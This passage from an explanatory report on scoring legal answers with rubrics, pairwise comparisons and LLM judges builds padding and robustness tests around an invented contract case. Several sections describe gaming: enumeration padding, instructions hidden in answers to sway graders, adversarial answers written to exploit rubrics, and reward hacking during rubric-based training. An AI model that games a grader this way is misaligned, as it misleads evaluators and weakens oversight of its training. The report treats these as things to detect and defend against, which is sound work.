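Yang and colleagues partly tested this objection by generating answers that were high in some qualities and low in others. GPT-5.4 favoured the answer with the higher average in 58% of paired comparisons and 45% of rubric comparisons, so pairs kept most of their advantage. However, no lawyers judged these answers, and an answer with mixed general qualities still differs from one that omits a deadline.

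Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of those criteria matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics may therefore have measured completeness fairly often and the other five qualities rarely.

In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) used language models to regrade exams from highly ranked US law schools. The exams covered civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, and Nagl reports that there were 205 student scripts. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric. Comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric did not raise the correlation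 further.

The two studies measured different things. Cope and colleagues tested how well a model could reproduce a professor's grades, and the professor's own rubric is a good guide to those. If the professor rewards students for listing everything, a method that reproduces the grades will too. Their result suggests that comparing answers in pairs adds little when there is a good rubric and the aim is to match its author's grades, but it doesn't show whether pairwise comparison would detect padding that the rubric misses.

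### GDPval and the cost of expert comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known benchmark based on expert comparisons. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked work by models and by a human professional without knowing who had produced each piece. A model's main score is how often its work beats the professional's.

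These tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and comparing the results took experts over an hour, far longer than the two minutes in *JudgmentBench*, partly because they also had to open spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Even so, the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other doesn't. An automated judge agreed with them 66% of the time, and less often when it graded answers from capable OpenAI models. The judge was a version of GPT-5, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

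Removing names doesn't always hide which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A judge who recognizes a model's style may let the model's reputation influence the choice.

### What a preference leaves out

A preference alone doesn't show why an answer lost. If Missed loses to Focused, its writer needs to know that the memo omitted the deadline. GDPval's experts had to justify their choices in detail, so the researchers could sort the reasons for losing. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. However, collecting these explanations takes much of the time that comparing answers in pairs is supposed to save.

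A win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss was. For the supplier, losing because the memo is slightly too long is very different from losing because it never mentions the deadline. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic".

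An answer's scores also depend on which other answers it is compared with. If an evaluator drops Complete from the table of five answers, Focused's average win rate rises from 69% to 79%, about what Complete had before, and its *θ* rises from 0.75 to 1.04, even though Focused itself hasn't changed. The Bradley-Terry model keeps the differences in *θ* between the remaining answers the same, but only if its assumption of a single scale of quality holds.

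The choice between win rates and fitted strengths can change a ranking. In Salinas and colleagues' study, NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the casebook, beat or tied every professor in direct comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model still ranked the best professor above it, because the model uses every comparison, including those against other opponents.

LLM judges can favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge would choose Complete over Focused 60% of the time, but coming first raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points. If Focused always comes first, Complete wins 45% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders brings the average back to 60%. As with comparisons between criteria, an evaluator can also treat a pair as a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order.

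### Combining pairs with other designs

Most of these weaknesses have partial remedies, which evaluators can combine.

The simplest fix is to change the judge's instructions. A judge for the supplier's case could be told to prefer the memo that identifies the material issues and makes the most urgent one clear, to count immaterial issues against a memo, and not to penalize it for covering minor issues that the client would want to know about. Such instructions may not be enough. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 not to reward verbosity by itself, and it chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The excellent answers were usually longer, so this result doesn't show whether the instruction worked. Testing the instruction requires pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

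An evaluator can also compare answers of similar length. If two memos of 800 words each discuss the supplier's case, the one that spends 300 of them on duress and mistake has less room for the deadline and can't make up for it by running longer. But cutting every answer to the same length would remove the advantage of a memo that is long for good reason. A statistical correction for length has the same problem. Under Yang and colleagues' assumption, the excellent answers would win 57% of pairs of equal length instead of 70%, and some of the lost advantage may have come from useful analysis. Length-matched pairs therefore work best as a check alongside unmatched ones. If an answer wins only when it is longer, a person should look at what the extra text contains.

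*Anchor answers* are a few fixed answers that every new answer is compared with, so that adding or removing a competitor doesn't change the other scores. GDPval uses human deliverables as anchors, one per task. One anchor is not always enough, because a comparison is most informative when either side could win. The information it gives about the difference in *θ* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of winning. This product falls from 0.25 in an even contest to about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. Anchors at several levels make a close contest more likely. Focused, the sorted list and Missed would make a good set for the supplier's case, because the results would show whether a new answer beats a padded memo and whether it beats one without the deadline.

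A judge can also use the rubric to guide an overall choice instead of adding up points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) combines this with an anchor on GDPval's tasks. A language model sees the rubric and the source files, compares each AI answer with the expert's, and records a win, a tie or a loss. The study balances the order of the two answers. Three judges agreed on 72% to 77% of pairs, which measures consistency between models, not agreement with experts. In law, a reference list could help the judge notice that Missed lacks the deadline. But the judge might simply count the listed issues in each answer, which would bring back the faults of a coverage score. Nagl notes that nobody has tested a version with anchors and a stated reason for each criterion.

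In Salinas and colleagues' study, professors chose between two answers and could also flag an answer as harmful to students. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their peers' answers. A similar flag for a missing or wrong decisive issue would work like a knockout criterion, marking the Missed memo as dangerous even when it beats a worse one.

Comparisons can also improve the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of responses while a model is training and uses another language model to turn the differences into new criteria. A small model trained this way did better on a fixed set of test rubrics than one trained only on the original human-written criteria. In the supplier's case, comparing Complete with the sorted list could produce a criterion against discussing issues that the facts don't raise. Experts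 would still have to approve each new criterion, because comparing Focused with Complete could just as easily produce one against mentioning interest.

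## Testing a scoring scheme with deliberately padded answers

The invented answers to the supplier help expose weaknesses in each scoring design. An evaluator can run the same kind of check on real answers before relying on a scheme, by changing an answer in a known way, such as adding issues that don't arise, and scoring it again.

### Making the variants

The test starts with real answers that at least two lawyers have ranked without seeing any scores. Each task needs a good, focused answer and a clearly weaker one. The set should run from poor to excellent, because padding may help some answers more than others. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) sampled this way to test an automated system that scores students' short answers about teamwork and similar skills, taking up to two answers to each question from each of ten score bands.

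The evaluator then decides how each change may affect the score and records this before scoring anything, as Nagl recommends. The table shows variants for the supplier's case.

| Variant | Example | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook issues | Duress, mistake and thirteen others | No rise |
| Near-miss issue | Whether the supplier misled the customer about the software | No rise |
| Duplicates | The time limit again, as "delay" and "loss of the right to sue" | No rise |
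| One-line mentions | One line per issue in place of the analysis | Fall |
| Generic checklist | Common contract issues, from someone who hasn't read the facts | Near zero |
| True minor issue | Interest, at the end of Focused | No fall |
| Valid unlisted issue | The clause about which court must hear disputes | No fall |
| Defensible alternative | The one-year limit is unenforceable, but sue within nine days anyway | No change |
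| Buried deadline | The time limit in last place | Fall |
| Missing deadline | No mention of the time limit | Fall below every acceptable answer |
| Promoted deadline | The time limit in first place instead of last | Rise |

The near-miss issue is included because it sounds relevant. The customer disputes that it accepted the software, so a careless writer might discuss misrepresentation, although nothing in the facts suggests it. A scheme that ignores order will fail the tests with the buried and promoted deadlines. The evaluator should decide in advance whether those failures matter.

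The variants themselves can be faulty. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model to add an issue that the supplier's facts don't raise, but the model writes about the court clause, which is relevant. A higher score would then be correct. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for LLM judges and checks whether each planned change suits the purpose of the score, whether the new text makes that change, and whether the expected effect holds for that text. The purpose matters because relevant detail that fills a gap should raise a coverage score but lower a score for concision. For legal answers, a lawyer should make these checks.

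The judge should see one answer at a time, without knowing which variants belong together. The evaluator in *LegalScope* works this way and sees neither the model's name nor any earlier scores.

Nagl also suggests testing the scheme with fake answers. A blank page, an off-topic answer and a copy of the facts should score near zero, and the reference solution should score high. Instructions hidden in an answer often sway rubric-based graders, so one variant should include them to test that they don't affect the score.

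### Three measures of robustness

Let *s* be an answer's score, averaged over repeated runs, and let *N* be the number of tasks. The *padding gain* is the average change when the evaluator pads an answer, and the *completeness loss* is the average drop when the evaluator adds a true issue:

$$\text{padding gain}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[s(a_t+\text{padding})-s(a_t)\big],$$

$$\text{completeness loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[s(a_t)-s(a_t+\text{true issue})\big].$$

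Neither value should exceed zero by more than the random variation between runs. The *overtaking rate* is the share of tasks in which the weaker answer, once padded, scores higher than the focused one, counting ties as half. The evaluator should also report this rate without padding, because a scheme may already rank some pairs wrongly.

The test result depends on the choice of padding. The fifteen textbook issues can't match anything on the supplier's list, so with a perfect judge they never raise a coverage score, and coverage would pass the test with a padding gain of zero. Enumeration gaming works because some guesses match the list. The evaluator can reproduce this by adding a generic checklist to Missed. If the checklist includes limitation periods, weighted coverage rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and the padded answer overtakes Focused, which scores 0.90. The person who writes the checklist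 must therefore not have seen the reference list.

Each measure needs a comparison with an unchanged copy of the answer. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for financial research from 3,079 Chinese analysts' reports and tested them with padding. When one of its judges rescored the same 30 unchanged reports, the average fell by 2.5 points out of 100. Without that check, the drop would have hidden a 2.5-point gain from padding.

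### How many tasks, runs and judges?

With 30 reports, Wang and colleagues could estimate the effect of padding to within about 2 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many, or about 120. Walsh and Ivan's simulations showed that measuring effects to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes at least 500 answers.

If no padded answer scores higher than its focused counterpart in 60 independent tasks, the true rate of such errors is below 5% with 95% confidence. Adding more variants of the same answers doesn't lower this limit much, because a scheme that misjudges one variant tends to misjudge the others.

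A pilot with 30 tasks is enough to find serious faults, and 60 is a reasonable minimum before publishing scores.

Scoring each answer three times is a sensible start. In the financial study, the random variation in one report's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points, and part of that variation came from a small change in the instructions. Averaging three runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.4 points if their errors are independent.

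Repeated runs can't remove an error that a judge makes every time, so the test also needs at least two judges, preferably from different companies. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used five judges and ran each one on every combination of two answer orders and three sets of instructions, which gave 30 judgements for each item.

The 11 variants, an unchanged copy and a paraphrase make 13 versions of the focused answer, and the weaker answer adds two more. With 60 tasks, three runs and two judges, this makes 5,400 gradings. Software can run these quickly, but lawyers have to check almost 800 variants. An evaluator can save time by reusing the same textbook issues in every contract case, although someone still has to confirm that none of them arises in that case.

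### Telling a bad rubric from a bad judge

When a padded answer gains points, the formula, the criteria or the judge may be at fault. The formula is the easiest to test. The evaluator enters the correct verdicts by hand and calculates the scores, as in the tables for the supplier. If Missed still scores higher than Focused, improving the judge will not fix the problem.

Lawyers can then apply the written criteria to a sample of the variants. If they also have to credit a one-line mention, the criteria are at fault. The grading guide in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* counts an issue as covered if the answer mentions its title, so a judge that gives coverage points for a bare list of titles is following the guide correctly. *BenGER* tells its judge to give no points for keywords unless the answer defines them and applies them to the facts, so its judge would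 be making a mistake if it credited a bare list.

Another check is to reverse a criterion. If "mentions the deadline" becomes "does not mention the deadline", the verdict on the same answer should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 medical conversations. The judge kept its original verdict 83% of the time on answers from one model and 68% on answers from another. Rewriting the rubric is unlikely to help if its wording hardly affects the judge's verdicts.

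Agreement between judges isn't enough to show that a rubric is hard to fool. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six sources of general-purpose rubrics and found that the source whose rubrics produced the most agreement was not the one whose rubrics were hardest to fool.

### What padding tests have found so far

Some results are encouraging. Walsh and Ivan's scoring system, which uses GPT-5 models, gave the original answers an average of 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28, a small gain, but one a student could get by memorizing the sentence. However, the original answers averaged only 54 words, so a judge was unlikely to lose track of what mattered.

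In Wang and colleagues' study of long reports, deleting the passages that answered one question cut that question's score by about two-thirds, from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Adding 40% more text, either irrelevant or repeated, produced no detectable gain, though the study could rule out only effects above about 3 points. It didn't test empty elaboration on the right topic. Its irrelevant text came from a different kind of research, like part of a divorce memo pasted into the advice to the supplier, which is much easier to recognize as padding than a page on duress in a contract case. The padding also didn't lower the scores, because they measure only completeness.

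Deliberate attacks do much better than pasted text. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, and another model read the rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. For the drug question, the rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that there were no trials. The attacker's answer scored 100, while an honest answer saying that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

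The attacker's unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubric. On 45 especially hard questions, no attack succeeded against rubrics that correctly stated what the evidence supports, so the questions could be graded. The benchmark also includes 48 questions that do have answers, because a rubric that always rewards refusing to answer would otherwise look perfect. Completeness variants serve the same purpose in a padding test, where a scheme that marks down every long answer would otherwise pass.

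The measured success rate of the attacks depends on who decides that an answer is bad. Qin and colleagues kept 45 of the attacks and their scores fixed and changed only the model that checked the answers for unsupported claims. The success rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on the model. A lawyer should therefore confirm that each padded answer is worse.

General test suites for LLM judges, such as *BabelJudge* (2026) and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), include tests of whether judges prefer longer answers. No legal benchmark seems to have published a full set of padding, completeness and priority tests. In a survey of legal grading that covers work up to October 2026, Nagl concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation. Nagl also warns that passing such tests shows only that the known attacks fail.

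### Repairing a rubric with adversarial answers

An evaluator can improve a rubric by using answers that score higher on it than they deserve. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this with RubricArmor, a system that uses language models for every step.

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. The usual judge checks whether the answer gets full marks.
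3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

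Yang and colleagues measured how often the better of two answers got the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. The rate was 70.1% with the original rubrics, 74.0% with the best competing method and 77.1% with RubricArmor. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a complete bad answer, possibly because some of the repairs penalized valid answers. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

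None of these tests involved law or padded issue lists. The quality judge accepts an attack only if the defect substantially harms the answer, and it might not classify fifteen extra issues as substantial harm. An evaluator who wants to catch padding would have to instruct the judge to treat hiding a deadline among immaterial issues as serious harm. The judge can also make mistakes, which then end up in the rubric.

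Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for omissions as well as loopholes. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer says what is still missing. Another model then turns the relevant omissions into new criteria. This method could have found the court clause that the supplier's experts overlooked. But a reviewer asked what is missing can nearly always think of something, so experts should review each suggestion as they would any other unlisted issue.

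Roy and colleagues edited existing criteria instead, for example by adding caps or stating what should not earn credit. After the edits, 36.0% of the attacks still got high scores, down from 46.4%, and agreement between judges barely changed.

### The designs side by side

The table collects the scores from earlier sections. It also includes the version of Complete that puts the court clause second, scored against a list that still omits the clause. An answer loses one point for each immaterial issue. To pass the cap, it only has to mention the time limit.

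| Design | Focused | Complete | Complete with court clause | Exhaustive | Exhaustive, sorted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted coverage | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Weighted coverage | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Deductions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cap of 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
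| All-pass | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| nDCG | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| nDCG, gain of −1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Unweighted coverage, weights, a cap and all-pass grading all give both padded lists full marks. Weights and the cap at least rank Focused above Missed, while unweighted coverage ranks Focused last and all-pass grading fails it.

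F1 and deductions both penalize padding, but neither accounts for the order of the issues. Deductions are safer, because adding the court clause still leaves Complete above Focused. Without a cap on deductions, though, enough minor issues would let Missed score higher than Focused.

Plain nDCG penalizes the hidden deadline but not the padding in the sorted list. With negative gains, it penalizes both, but it also somewhat lowers the score of the version with the court clause. The unweighted Brier score penalizes padding heavily, but it ranks Missed above Focused and penalizes adding the valid court clause exactly as much as omitting the deadline.

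### Combining F1, a cap and order

Since the designs fail in different places, an evaluator can combine them. A simple version averages the weighted F-score with plain nDCG and then applies a cap:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(c,\ \frac{F_\beta+\text{nDCG}}{2}\right).$$

The cap *c* is 0.40 if the answer never mentions the deadline, 0.60 if it mentions the deadline without explaining what will happen in nine days, and 1 otherwise. As before, Focused and Complete explain the deadline, while the exhaustive answers give every issue one line.

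| Answer | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete with court clause | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Exhaustive | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Missed | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both versions put the good answers far ahead of the other three. With β at 1, the court clause still drops Complete below Focused, and Exhaustive is only 0.01 ahead of Missed, well within the noise. Setting β to 2 fixes both problems and discourages careful writers less. A writer who has covered the three issues in Focused gains from adding the issue of interest at the end if it has more than a 43% chance of being material, compared with 70% when β is 1. Leaving unlisted issues out of the calculation until the experts have reviewed them would bring the version with the court clause back to 1.00 with either value of β.

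The cap is still necessary because, in the case with twenty minor issues, the average (with β at 1) is higher for Missed (0.73) than for Focused (0.68). The cap lowers Missed to 0.40.

With the same formula and β again at 1, adding the fifteen textbook issues to the end of Focused lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.61. Adding interest at the end raises it to 0.97, but putting interest first lowers it to 0.85, so the completeness test needs to specify where the new issue goes. Moving the deadline to the end of Complete lowers its score by 0.13. Ending Missed with the generic checklist, with the deadline last, raises its score from 0.40 to 0.52. The padded answer no longer overtakes Focused, but guessing still raises the score a little. An evaluator could prevent this by applying the 0.40 cap to bare mentions too, but the sorted list would then score no better than Missed.

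These figures are for a hypothetical judge that makes no mistakes, so the evaluator has to rerun the whole test with the judge that will do the grading.

### Testing again after training

A scheme that passes these tests may still fail once someone trains a model on its scores, because the model can learn kinds of padding that the tests didn't cover. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to one rubric. This suggests having other experts write a second reference list for each task and never using it in training. If scores rise on the first list but not on the second, the model has probably learned to match the first list without getting better at spotting issues.

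Yang and colleagues ran a check of this kind with RubricArmor. They trained three small models on general queries, then tested them on 1,000 health conversations using physicians' criteria not used in training. All three models improved on all five qualities measured, including accuracy and completeness. The researchers also compared win rates with and without a correction for length. For one model, a competing method won slightly more often than RubricArmor before the correction (40.0% against 39.6%) but less often after it (31.9% against 33.6%), so some of its advantage probably came from longer answers.

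At several points during training, lawyers should also compare the trained model's legal memos with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric. If the trained model has started adding a certain kind of passage, the evaluator can paste similar passages into the original test answers and measure the padding gain again. This shows whether the scheme rewards the new habit or the model has improved in some other way.

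The same test is worth repeating whenever the judge changes, even if nobody has trained anything. Nagl cites a study in which updates to a model changed how severely it graded by up to 133 points out of 1,000. After such a change, a fixed tolerance or cap could give different results for the same answers.
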